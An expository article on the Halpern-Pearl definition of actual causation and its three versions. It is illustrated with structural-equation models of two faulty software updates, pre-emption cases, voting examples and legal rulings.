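# The Halpern-Pearl Definition of Actual Causation and Its Use in Analysing System Failures

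## Causal models and the but-for test

The Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation is a mathematical rule for deciding which events caused an outcome, such as a system failure. Joseph Halpern of Cornell University and Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, both computer scientists, published a first version in 2001 and a second in 2005. Halpern changed it again in 2015. All three versions start from a much older idea, the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test gives sensible answers for many failures, but it goes wrong when something else would have produced the same outcome anyway. Most of the definition is there to handle such cases.

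An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "Smoking causes lung cancer" describes a general tendency, which can hold even if one smoker's cancer came from something else. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts such general claims with the claim that a car's faulty brakes, and not the rain, caused an accident. Similarly, an engineer may know that memory leaks tend to crash servers, but whether a leak crashed a particular server last Tuesday depends on what else happened that day. People usually make claims about actual causes after the fact, as Hitchcock (2021) observes in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, and these claims bear directly on moral responsibility and legal liability.

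In *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour describe theories of actual causation as applying when almost everything else is known: which other events occurred, and how each event can depend on the others. An investigator with complete logs and the source code is close to that position, but may still not know which events to list as causes.

### A model of two faulty updates

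Teams A and B maintain the same online service. On the same night, each releases an update with a fault serious enough to crash the service. The installer applies team A's update first, and the service crashes before the installer reaches team B's. If team A had released nothing, the installer would have applied team B's update, and the service would still have crashed. Intuitively, team A's update caused the crash and team B's did not.

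A formal analysis requires a causal model, which is a set of variables and the equations that relate them. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2000, revised until 2005) divides the variables into two groups. Exogenous variables get their values from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. Here, two exogenous variables, UA and UB, represent whatever led each team to release its update or hold it back. There are five endogenous variables, each equal to 1 if the event it represents happens and 0 if it does not.

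| Variable | Event | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Team A releases its faulty update | A = UA |
| B | Team B releases its faulty update | B = UB |
| CA | Team A's update crashes the service | CA = A |
| CB | Team B's update crashes the service | CB = B AND NOT CA |
| F | The service is down | F = CA OR CB |

The condition "AND NOT CA" represents the order of installation. It means that team B's update can crash the service only if team A's has not already done so.

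These are structural equations, so each one represents a separate mechanism, and someone could change one mechanism and leave the others working. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. CA = A means that whether the update is released determines whether it crashes the service, so shielding the service from the crash would not change whether the update was released.

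A model M consists of a signature and a set of functions. The signature lists the outside variables, the inside variables and the possible values of each. Each inside variable has one function, which returns its value given the values of all the other variables. A variable's values aren't limited to 0 and 1; they could be queue lengths or response times.

Both papers concentrate on acyclic models, in which the inside variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one, as in A, B, CA, CB, F. Many real systems have feedback, such as when retries add load and load produces more retries. Halpern and Pearl argue that a modeller can always handle feedback by putting time stamps on the events. Load at one second and load at the next become separate variables, which turns the loop into a sequence.

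A context, written u, is a choice of values for the outside variables. In an acyclic model the context fixes everything else, because one can solve the equations in order. On the night of the crash UA = 1 and UB = 1, so:

- A = 1 and B = 1
- CA = A = 1
- CB = B AND NOT CA = 1 AND NOT 1 = 0
- F = CA OR CB = 1 OR 0 = 1

These are the actual values. The pair (M, u), read as "model M in context u", identifies this one history. M describes how the service behaves in general, and u specifies the circumstances of that night.

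The definition may seem circular, since the equations already describe what influences what. Halpern and Pearl accept this description of the equations, and say that they never set out to reduce causation to something non-causal. Their definition uses general causal knowledge, of the kind that physics or a system's documentation might supply, to judge what caused a particular event. As a result, only inside variables can be causes. No variable in the table stands for the power supply, so the power supply cannot count as a cause of this outage, however necessary it was.

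### Changing one thing by hand

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. The notation [X set to x] means "if someone forced X to take the value x". So [A set to 0](F = 1), evaluated in (M, u), means "in model M and context u, if someone forced A to be 0, F would be 1".

To check whether that statement is true, we replace the equation A = UA with A = 0. The context stays the same, so UA is still 1, but no remaining equation uses it. B is also still 1. The other equations then give CA = A = 0, CB = B AND NOT CA = 1 AND NOT 0 = 1, and F = 0 OR 1 = 1. The statement is true because the service still goes down without team A's release, this time through team B's update.

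An intervention on a variable affects only what is downstream of it. Under [CA set to 0], team A has still released its update and the installer has still run it, but the service somehow survives. Hitchcock compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a small miracle makes the change and leaves the past alone. Without this asymmetry, the but-for test could count a crash as a cause of the release that preceded it.

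### The but-for test

With interventions in hand the test takes two lines. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome in (M, u) if

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred, and
2. there is some other value x′ such that under [X set to x′] the outcome does not occur.

Courts have long used the test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In philosophy it goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) developed Hume's remark into a theory based on possible worlds. In this theory, "without c, e would not have occurred" is true if some world lacking both c and e is closer to ours than any world that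 lacks c but has e. Solving the equations after an intervention is, in effect, a simple way of finding that closest world.

The test works well when there is no backup cause. Suppose a server has a memory leak (L = 1) and the script that should restart it is broken (S = 1). The service goes down (F = 1) exactly when both faults are present, so F = L AND S. The service stays up under [L set to 0] and also under [S set to 0], so each fault is a but-for cause, as a sensible investigator would conclude. The U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a road accident with the same structure, in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn.

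When an outcome has two causes, some readers may still want to know which is "the" cause. Lewis deliberately set that question aside. People single out the abnormal cause, the blameworthy one, or the one they want to discuss, but he thought the first question was what makes something one of the causes at all.

The but-for test does much worse on the two updates. The table gives the value of every variable on the actual night and under each intervention that might matter.

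| | A | B | CA | CB | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [A set to 0] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [B set to 0] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [CA set to 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [CB set to 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [A set to 0, B set to 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The service would still have gone down if team A had not released its update, and the same is true for team B. Under the but-for test, neither release caused the outage, although the service would have stayed up if neither team had released its update. That is the desired result for team B, but it is absurd for team A, whose update crashed the service.

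### Pre-emption

The but-for test fails in cases of pre-emption, where one event causes the outcome and so prevents a second event from causing it, though the second would have sufficed. Hitchcock traces the recognition of this problem to a 1925 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Halpern and Pearl open with a legal example in which two fires advance on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. They note that many juries would consider the earlier fire the actual cause even if the later one would certainly have destroyed the house.

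In the standard example from the philosophical literature, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The two-updates story has the same structure. Replacing A with "Suzy throws", B with "Billy throws", CA with "Suzy's rock hits", CB with "Billy's rock hits" and F with "the bottle shatters" gives the equations Halpern and Pearl use.

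They also explain why the model needs the intermediate variables. With only A, B and the equation F = A OR B, the two teams are interchangeable, so no definition based on the equations could treat them differently. The model needs a variable whose value depends on which team's update did the damage. CB is that variable, and in practice an investigator would read its value from the installation log.

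Lewis knew that pre-emption was a problem for his account, so he treated but-for dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. He required only a chain of events, each depending on the one before. This works for some pre-emption cases. Suppose team B watches the release channel and holds its update back whenever team A releases one, so that B = NOT A and CB = B. The outage does not depend on team A's release, because team B's update would have crashed the service if team A had released nothing. But CA = 1 depends on A = 1, and F = 1 depends on CA = 1. If team A's update had gone out and somehow failed to crash the service, team B would already have held its own update back, and the service would have stayed up. These two dependences form the chain Lewis requires from team A's release to the outage.

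In the original story, Team B has not stood down, and its update is next in the queue. As the table shows, no change to A, B, CA or CB alone brings F to 0, so F = 1 depends on none of them and no chain of dependence can reach it. Adding steps between release and crash does not help, as Hitchcock points out for the rock-throwing version. Cases like this are called late pre-emption because the backup process is still under way when the outcome occurs.

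Lewis's use of chains of dependence also counts too many events as causes. Suppose a monitoring system detects a faulty update and rolls it back before it does any harm. The rollback depends on the release, and the service's staying up depends on the rollback, so by Lewis's rule the faulty release is a cause of the service staying up, which hardly anyone would accept. Hitchcock makes the same point with an example in which Billy jumps in to block Suzy's rock. Lewis later responded to doubts about how his theory treated pre-emption by proposing a revision that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls fairly radical.

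### Overdetermination

Suppose instead that the installer pushes both updates at the same instant and both crash the service. The equation for CB becomes CB = B, and on the night CA and CB are both 1. This is overdetermination, in which two or more events each bring about, or would alone have sufficed for, the same outcome at once. Under the but-for test, neither release is a cause, because the service would still fail if only one of them were removed. Unlike in the original story, the teams' roles do not differ, so even a better test could not distinguish between them.

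It is less clear what the right answer should be. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote, saying that he had no firm opinions about them and so could not use them to test a theory. Hitchcock reports that most people count both events as causes, but he allows that they might instead be parts of one joint cause. "Neither" is the hardest answer to accept, because it means that neither of two faulty releases caused an outage they plainly produced.

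The UK Supreme Court considered a related question in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021). The policies covered businesses for interruption caused by disease within a set distance of their premises, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that local cases of Covid-19 had not caused the interruption, because cases elsewhere would have led the government to impose the same restrictions. The court refused to apply the but-for test and treated each case of illness as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions. The ruling goes further than the example of two faulty updates, because no single infection would have led to the restrictions by itself. The court said that whether a causal link is enough for a payout depends on what the parties to the insurance contract agreed. But it found nothing in the concept of causation that prevents an event from being a cause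 of an outcome that would have happened without it.

Halpern and Pearl reach the same view of team A's release by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances, such as a night when team B released nothing.

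## The 2001 and 2005 definitions: testing a cause in changed circumstances

If team B had released nothing, the outage would have depended on team A's release. Halpern and Pearl call this contingent dependence and built their 2001 definition on it. In their example of the two fires, the loss of the house depends on the first fire if we suppose that the second never started, or that firefighters reached the house after the first fire arrived but before the second did.

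But the same reasoning also applies to team B. If team A had released nothing, the outage would have depended on team B's release, which in fact did no harm. The definition therefore needs a rule about which changes of circumstance to allow. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl require that a change not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. They took two attempts to make this precise, and Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the result as perhaps the most prominent current definition of actual causation.

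### The three conditions

The suspected cause, written X = x, can be a single event such as A = 1 or several events joined by "and". The outcome, written φ, can be any logical combination of events. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in model M and context u, and "¬φ" means that φ is false. In the 2001 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) when it passes three tests:

- AC1. Both X = x and φ are true in (M, u).
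- AC2. One can split the endogenous variables into two sets, Z and W, with X in Z, and choose values x′ for X and w for W, so that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X set to x′, W set to w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X set to x, W set to w, Z′ set to its actual values] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z.
- AC3. No smaller group of events taken from X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. If dropping a lit match caused a forest fire, then "dropping the match and sneezing" would also pass AC1 and AC2, but AC3 rules it out because the sneeze isn't needed.

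AC2 is the core of the definition. Z contains the suspected cause and the variables through which it brings about the outcome, which Halpern and Pearl call the active causal process. W, the contingency set, contains the remaining variables. To show that X = x is a cause, an analyst has to find a witness, which consists of a set W, values w at which to hold its variables, and an alternative value x′ for the suspected cause. The values w need not be the actual ones. The context stays the same, so in the story of the two updates UB is still 1 even though team B's release does not happen.

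AC2(a) is the necessity clause. With W held at w, changing the suspected cause must make the outcome disappear. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, and Halpern proves that any single event that passes it is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

AC2(b) is the sufficiency clause. With W still at w, returning the suspected cause to its actual value must restore the outcome. The outcome must also hold if the analyst then returns any subset of the variables in Z to their actual values. This last requirement distinguishes team A from team B.

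### Applying the conditions to the two updates

The test for A = 1 uses W = {B} with B held at 0, so Z = {A, CA, CB, F}. The test for B = 1 swaps A and B, so W = {A} and A is held at 0.

| Suspected cause | Clause | Intervention | CA | CB | F | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | Necessity | [A set to 0, B set to 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| A = 1 | Sufficiency | [A set to 1, B set to 0] | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |
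| B = 1 | Necessity | [B set to 0, A set to 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| B = 1 | Sufficiency, nothing returned | [B set to 1, A set to 0] | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| B = 1 | Sufficiency, CB returned | [B set to 1, A set to 0, CB set to 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

Team A's release passes. In the second row, CA, CB and F already have their actual values, so resetting any of them to those values changes nothing. Team B's release fails in the last row. Team B's update did not crash the service on the actual night, so CB was 0, and when CB is reset to 0, team B's release is no longer enough to bring the service down.

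One failed witness does not rule out B = 1 as a cause, because another might work, but none does. Team B's release has no influence on CA, so the service can stay up under AC2(a) only if the witness forces CA to 0, either directly or through A. F then depends on CB alone. If CB is in Z, the analyst can return it to 0 under AC2(b), and the service stays up. If CB is in W, AC2(a) requires holding it at 0, and it is still 0 under AC2(b). AC2(b) fails in both cases. It also fails if the witness holds F itself at 0.

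Without the sufficiency clause, B = 1 would count as a cause, as Halpern points out for the equivalent case of Billy's rock. Every other event that occurred would too, because an analyst could put F in W and hold it at 0, making the outage "disappear" whatever the suspected cause was.

The witness for A = 1 also gives the path from release to outage. Halpern and Pearl prove that any variable in Z whose value does not change under AC2(a) can move into W without affecting the verdict. CB is 0 throughout, so it can move. Z then contains only A, CA and F, the path by which team A's update caused the outage.

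If the installer pushes both updates at the same instant, so that CB = B, each release is a cause. Holding B at 0 makes the outage depend on A, and holding A at 0 makes it depend on B. This case shows why the definition allows W to take values it did not actually have. Halpern and Pearl note that AC2(b) would hold automatically if variables could be frozen only at their actual values, but they thought this restriction would exclude some genuine causes. Here, with CB frozen at its actual value of 1, the service is down whatever team A does.

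The definition does not allow causes joined by "or", such as "team A or team B released a faulty update". Some readers may prefer to call this the cause, since the service would have stayed up if that statement had been false. Halpern and Pearl had no strong intuition about such causes and thought little was lost by leaving them out. Halpern and Pass have since restated the definition in a more abstract form that does allow them.

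The definition also correctly implies that releasing a faulty update, which a monitoring system then rolls back, is not a cause of the service staying up, whereas Lewis's chains of dependence imply that it is. If nobody had released the update, the service would have stayed up whatever the monitoring system did, so no permissible change of circumstances makes the service's survival depend on the release. Under the definition, then, a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final outcome. Halpern and Pearl accept this, and can do so because they don't need chains to deal with pre-emption.

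Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on how an investigator words the outcome. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Under their definition, the rain is a cause of the forest's burning in June, but not of its burning. Similarly, if an engineer restarts a server that leaks memory and this postpones its crash from Monday to Tuesday, the restart is a cause of the server's crashing on Tuesday, but not of its crashing.

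### The causal beam and the vote-counting machine

AC2(b) grew out of Pearl's earlier work. In 1998 he defined actual causes using a construction he called a causal beam, which he revised in a book two years later. The causal beam relies on sustenance, which means that some events are enough to keep a result in place whatever values other variables take. For each variable, the analyst keeps only the inputs that together sustain its actual value, then applies the but-for test to what remains.

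Halpern and Pearl found a simple case in which this goes wrong. Two people both vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass. The variables are V1 and V2 for the votes, M = V1 + V2 for the total counted by a machine, and P, which is 1 if M is at least 1. The actual total is 2, and neither vote can sustain that total without the other, so the analyst cannot set either vote aside. Changing one vote only reduces the total to 1, so the measure still passes. The causal beam therefore yields no cause for the measure's passing.

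Under the 2001 definition each vote is a cause. For V1 = 1, let W = {V2} and hold V2 at 0. The measure then fails if V1 is 0 and passes if V1 is 1. When V1 is 1, the total is 1 rather than its actual value of 2, but the measure still passes if the total is set back to 2. AC2(b) lets intermediate variables change as long as the outcome stays the same. Halpern and Pearl argue that a stricter rule would be unworkable, since one can always imagine that changing one variable has some slight effect on another. This is true of software, where almost any change alters a counter or a timestamp.

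Halpern and Pearl did keep a version of sustenance as an optional condition. X = x is a strong cause if, in addition to meeting the other conditions, setting X to x guarantees the outcome for every possible setting of W. They use an example to show that this is too strong a requirement in general. Two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would burn down the forest. Each arsonist could also have felt guilty and called the fire department in time to save it, though neither did. One match alone is then not a strong cause, because the other arsonist might have called. Only the two matches together qualify, and it seems strange that a phone call nobody made should have this effect.

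### The prisoner and the 2005 clause

In 2003 Pearl and a co-author, Hopkins, published a counterexample to the 2001 definition. There are two ways for a prisoner to die: B fires a gun that A has loaded, or C fires one that he loaded himself. The letters now stand for these people's actions, and D stands for the prisoner's death:

D = (A AND B) OR C

A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner, who dies. So A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. A's action should not be a cause, because nobody fired the gun that A loaded.

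Under the 2001 definition, however, A = 1 passes. Let W = {B, C}, and hold B at 1 and C at 0. Then B shoots and C does not, so the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not, which satisfies both clauses. Returning variables in Z to their actual values ruled out team B, but it cannot rule out A = 1, because Z contains only A and D. The witness depends on a shot that B did not actually fire, and the 2001 clause allows this.

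The 2005 version replaces AC2(b) with a stronger clause:

In model M with context u, φ holds when X is set to x, the variables in W′ are set to their values in w, and the variables in Z′ are set to their actual values, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

An analyst now also has to check the outcome when only a subset of W, called W′, is set to its changed values. The other variables in W follow their own equations. The prisoner example has four combinations to check, all with A = 1.

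| Changes in force | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to 1, C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's loading the gun fails the test in the third row. If C holds his fire and B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner survives, so loading the gun was not sufficient. No other witness would work, because A makes a difference to D only when B is 1 and C is 0, and any witness therefore has to include both changes. Under the 2001 clause, only the fourth row matters.

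The 2005 definition gives the same results for the two updates as the 2001 definition. The witness for A = 1 alters only one variable, so the only new case to check is the one where that variable is left unaltered, which is what actually happened that night. Team B's release had already failed the weaker 2001 clause, so it fails the 2005 clause too.

### Causes made of several events

AC3 allows a cause to be a group of events, provided that no smaller group would do. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the 2001 definition every cause is a single event when the model has finitely many variables. With the stronger clause of the 2005 definition, this is no longer true, although Halpern and Pearl stated at the time that it was. Halpern (2008) showed their mistake with another election example in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*.

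Voters A and B both vote for a candidate. Two optical scanners, C1 and C2, record B's vote. The candidate wins if A votes for her, or if both scanners record a vote. A has access to the scanners, and will set both to 0 if he does not vote for her. So each scanner's reading is 1 only if A = 1 and B = 1, and

WIN = A OR (C1 AND C2).

The actual value of every variable is 1. We test the two readings, C1 = 1 and C2 = 1, together as a cause, with W = {A} and A held at 0. The candidate then loses if both readings are 0 and wins if both are 1. The candidate also wins if both readings are 1 and A keeps its actual value of 1, so the pair passes AC2.

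Any witness for C1 = 1 alone has to hold A at 0, since otherwise the candidate wins regardless of the scanners, and C2 at 1, since otherwise C1 would make no difference. Under the 2001 clause that is enough, and C1 = 1 is a cause by itself. The 2005 clause also requires checking what happens with A at 0 and C2 left to its own equation. C2 then falls to 0, because A tampers with it, and the candidate loses even though C1 is 1. So C1 = 1 fails, and C2 = 1 fails for the same reason. Under the 2005 version the two readings are a cause only as a pair, and each is part of a cause.

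Halpern also explains that nobody had noticed because the standard examples in philosophy and law are mostly about acts that no other variable in the model can influence, such as throwing a rock or dropping a match. In those cases, a group of events never qualifies as a cause. In models of engineered systems, a sensor reading or a process's status usually depends on other variables, as the scanner readings do, so an analyst who uses the 2005 version and tests events only one at a time may miss a cause.

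### Whether the change was needed

Halpern later doubted whether the prisoner case called for a new clause. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, revisits a suggestion that he and Hitchcock had made, which was to keep the 2001 definition and improve the model. Add a variable E for "B fires a gun that A loaded", so that

E = A AND B, and D = E OR C.

E was actually 0, so when an analyst holds B at 1 and C at 0 to make the outcome depend on A, AC2(b) now requires checking what happens with E set back to 0. The prisoner then survives, so A = 1 fails the 2001 clause. Like CB in the example of the two updates, E records that a possible route to the outcome was not taken.

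Halpern proves that this works in general. Whenever a single event is a cause of another under the 2001 clause but not under the 2005 clause, one can add variables until the first event is no longer a cause under the 2001 clause either. The added variables don't change how the original variables respond to interventions on one another. Going back to the 2001 clause would make every cause a single event again and make causes easier to compute.

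The added variables can be peculiar, though. For the prisoner, the general recipe yields a variable that is 1 only if A loads, B shoots and C does not shoot. Adding it works, but few people would think to include it. In the worst case, the recipe needs a separate variable for every witness it has to rule out. Halpern also doubts that one could automate an analysis this way without a principled method for choosing the added variables. In Beer and colleagues' work on software errors, the program's specification determines the variables, and some of their examples get the right verdict only under the 2005 clause.

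*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) argues more broadly that repairing a definition one counterexample at a time is unlikely to produce a satisfactory account, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. It proposes starting instead from the NESS test in legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for the outcome. Pearl also discussed that idea before turning to sustenance and causal beams. The history of AC2(b) lends this argument some support, since a clause written to handle one example about a prisoner changed what kind of thing a cause could be, and Halpern and Pearl did not notice. But the NESS test needs an account of when a set of events is sufficient. Halpern had found in 2008 that the legal literature lacked a clear one, so he borrowed from the Halpern-Pearl definition to supply it.

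## The 2015 definition: holding other variables at their actual values

Three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp. Each has three positions, −1, 0 and 1, and the lamp is on when at least two switches are in the same position. Suppose A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match. Switch A matches neither of them, so its position seems irrelevant.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, however, A = 1 is a cause of the lamp being on. The philosopher Brad Weslake devised the example, and Halpern's witness holds B at 1 and C at −1. The lamp is then on if A is at 1, because A matches B, and off if A is at 0, because all three positions differ. That satisfies the necessity clause. The 2005 sufficiency clause also requires the lamp to be on when A is at 1 and B keeps its real position, and it is, because B then matches C.

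Livengood (2013), in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios*, found a similar problem in elections. Suppose 17 people vote for Adams and 2 vote for Baker. If those are the only options, Baker's voters are not causes of Adams's victory, because their only alternative was to vote for Adams. Now suppose a third candidate, Clark, is also on the ballot and nobody votes for her.

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Result |
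| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual vote | 17 | 2 | 0 | Adams wins |
| Eight Adams voters switch to Clark | 9 | 2 | 8 | Adams wins |
| One Baker voter also switches to Clark | 9 | 1 | 9 | Tie |

Once eight people have switched, a single Baker voter determines whether Adams wins or ties. The sufficiency clause also holds, because if some of the eight switch back to Adams, he wins by more. Under both older definitions, each vote against Adams is therefore a cause of his victory, but only because Clark was on the ballot.

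In 2014 Halpern dealt with both examples by changing the models. For the lamp, he added variables that record which positions match. For the election, he suggested treating the votes of firm supporters as fixed from outside the model. A year later he wrote that such repairs did not always seem satisfactory, and he changed the definition.

### Circumstances that never arose

Both witnesses rely on something that did not happen. Switch B was never at 1, so A and B never matched. Nobody voted for Clark, so the race was never close. The sufficiency clause is supposed to filter out irrelevant changes of this kind, but it only requires that the outcome survive when an analyst undoes some of them. In both cases the actual outcome was secure enough to meet that requirement easily.

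The older definitions can give odd results, as in a pollution example from Halpern. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. It takes 80 kilograms to kill them. The larger polluter is a but-for cause, since 60 kilograms would not have been enough. Under the older definitions, whether the smaller polluter is also a cause depends on what the larger one *could* have dumped, not just on what it did dump. If the model allows the larger company to dump 50 kilograms, the smaller company is a cause, because its 60 would then have made the difference. If the model allows only 0 or 100, the smaller company is not a cause.

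Fischer, in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, contrasts accounts that keep other factors as they actually were with accounts that may change them. Philosophers have generally thought the second kind more powerful because they can handle overdetermination, but critics including Livengood and Weslake have found them too permissive. In 2015 Halpern nevertheless adopted the stricter rule, which he and Pearl had earlier rejected.

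He argues that it fits how people defend such verdicts. When asked why Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, people point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. Similarly, an engineer asked about the two faulty updates would point to the installation log.

### The modified clause

AC1 and AC3 stay as they were: the suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing unnecessary. A single clause, which Halpern labels AC2(aᵐ), with "m" for "modified", replaces both parts of AC2:

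There is a set W of endogenous variables, none of them in X, and a choice of alternative values x′ for X, such that if w is the list of values that the variables in W have in (M, u), then

(M, u) ⊨ [X set to x′, W set to w] ¬φ.

An analyst may hold any of the other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. If changing the suspected cause then prevents the outcome, the clause holds. As before, when W is empty, this is the but-for test.

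The witness is still the triple (W, w, x′), but w must now equal the actual values of W, so the analyst chooses only which variables to freeze (W) and how to change the suspected cause (x′). *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which develops algorithms for finding causes, describes the variables in W as keeping their actual values in a world where the cause does not happen. That world can still be unusual, because freezing a variable overrides its equation.

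The older definitions needed a sufficiency clause to check that restoring the suspected cause also restores the outcome. Here that is automatic, and the proof is short:

1. Put X back to its actual value x, keep any of the variables in W at w, and return any other variables to their actual values.
2. Every intervention now sets a variable to a value it had anyway. The actual history therefore satisfies the new equations as well as those that remain from the original model.
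3. An acyclic model has only one solution in a given context, so the actual history is that solution.
4. By AC1, φ is true in the actual history.

The restriction also makes special treatment unnecessary for the prisoner example, which prompted the 2005 clause. The death would depend on A's loading the gun only if an analyst made B fire it, which the restriction rules out because B did not fire. The restriction also prevents an analyst from putting the outcome into W and holding it at 0, since the actual value of an outcome that occurred is 1.

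When a suspected cause consists of several events, all of them have to change. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) states this requirement in the clause itself, while in Halpern's version it follows from AC3. If one event kept its actual value, the analyst could move it into W, and the remaining events would satisfy the clause without it, so the original group would fail AC3.

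### The test step by step

To test whether X = x is a cause of φ:

1. Fix the model M and the context u, and solve the equations to get the actual value of every variable.
2. Check AC1. If X = x or φ is false, stop, because X = x is not a cause.
3. Choose alternative values x′, different from the actual value for every variable in X.
4. Choose a set W from the remaining variables. Hold it at its actual values, set X to x′ and solve the equations again. If φ is now false, record the witness and go to step 5. If φ is still true, try another W. When no sets are left, go back to step 3 and try another x′. If every combination fails, X = x is not a cause.
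5. Check minimality by repeating steps 3 and 4 for every smaller group of events taken from X = x. If one of them passes, the original group is not a cause. Otherwise it is. A single event passes this step automatically.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* sets out the test for a loan decision by listing the candidate causes, their alternative values, the variables held fixed and the result. A lender turns down Alice, who has bad credit, although she has not failed a credit check. To test whether her gender was a cause, an analyst can change it while holding "check failed" at its actual value of 0, so that her bad credit cannot become a substitute reason for the refusal. The user also specifies in advance which variables are suspects and which are available as witnesses.

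In the story of the two updates, CA = A, CB = B AND NOT CA, and F = CA OR CB. Every variable except CB had the actual value 1. Apart from the suspected release and the outage, three variables can be held fixed, which gives eight possible sets. The table covers all eight for each team. In the first column, "other release" means B when A is the suspect, and A when B is the suspect.

| Held at actual values (W) | CA, CB, F under [A set to 0] | CA, CB, F under [B set to 0] |
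| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Other release | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| CA | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| CB | 0, 0, **0** | 1, 0, 1 |
| Other release, CA | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Other release, CB | 0, 0, **0** | 1, 0, 1 |
| CA, CB | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Other release, CA, CB | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Adding F to any of these sets would hold F at 1, so no such set can work, and the table leaves them out.

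Team A's release is a cause, and the simplest witness is W = {CB}, with CB held at 0 and A changed to 0. Given that team B's update did not crash the service, the service would have stayed up if team A had released nothing. Team A's release was also a cause under the older definitions, but we showed this by supposing that team B had released nothing. Here team B still releases its update, and we hold fixed only the fact that it did not crash the service.

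Team B's release is not a cause. Removing it changes nothing else in the model, because the service had already crashed and CB is 0 with or without the release. Freezing variables can block the side effects of a change, but this change has none, so all eight rows in the release's column are identical.

Team B's release also isn't part of any larger group that counts as a cause. The service can stay up only if CA is 0, so any group that passes must change A, CA or the outage itself. Each of those events passes on its own, so AC3 excludes any group that adds team B's release to one of them.

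### Joint causes

The result depends on having CB in the model. Suppose an investigator uses only the equation F = A OR B. When testing A = 1, the only other variable to hold fixed is B, whose actual value is 1. The service is down whatever team A does, so A = 1 fails AC2(aᵐ). B = 1 fails for the same reason. But if neither team releases its update, the service stays up. The two releases together therefore pass AC2(aᵐ), and since neither passes alone, they are a joint cause. Under the older definitions, each release is a cause by itself.

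The verdict is also a joint cause when the installer pushes both updates at the same instant and both crash the service. That matches what happened, but in the original story the verdict is joint because the coarse model leaves out a detail. An investigator who gets a joint cause should therefore check whether the logs contain a detail that separates the two events.

Joint causes let the 2015 definition distinguish two situations that look alike under the older ones. In the earlier example of the memory leak and the broken restart script, the server fails only if both faults are present, so each fault is a cause on its own under all three definitions. If either fault had been enough, the older definitions would still list two causes, but the 2015 definition would give one cause made of both events. Similarly, each company that polluted the river would be a cause if it took 120 kilograms to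 kill the fish, but only the two together would be if 50 kilograms were enough. Halpern considers this distinction arguably an advantage, but says the same of calling each event a cause outright.

It sounds strange to deny that team A's release caused the outage when both updates crashed the service. In slides surveying the subject, Halpern suggests two ways to think about this. One is that what people ordinarily call a cause is a single member of a joint cause. The other is to read the joint cause as an either-or statement, which would be a but-for cause of the outage. However, only the more abstract version by Halpern and Pass allows causes of that form.

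### Parts of causes in the older definitions

Each event in a cause is part of a cause, even if it is the only event. By Halpern's Theorem 2.3, if X = x is part of a cause of φ under the 2015 definition, then it is a cause of φ under both the 2001 and the 2005 definitions.

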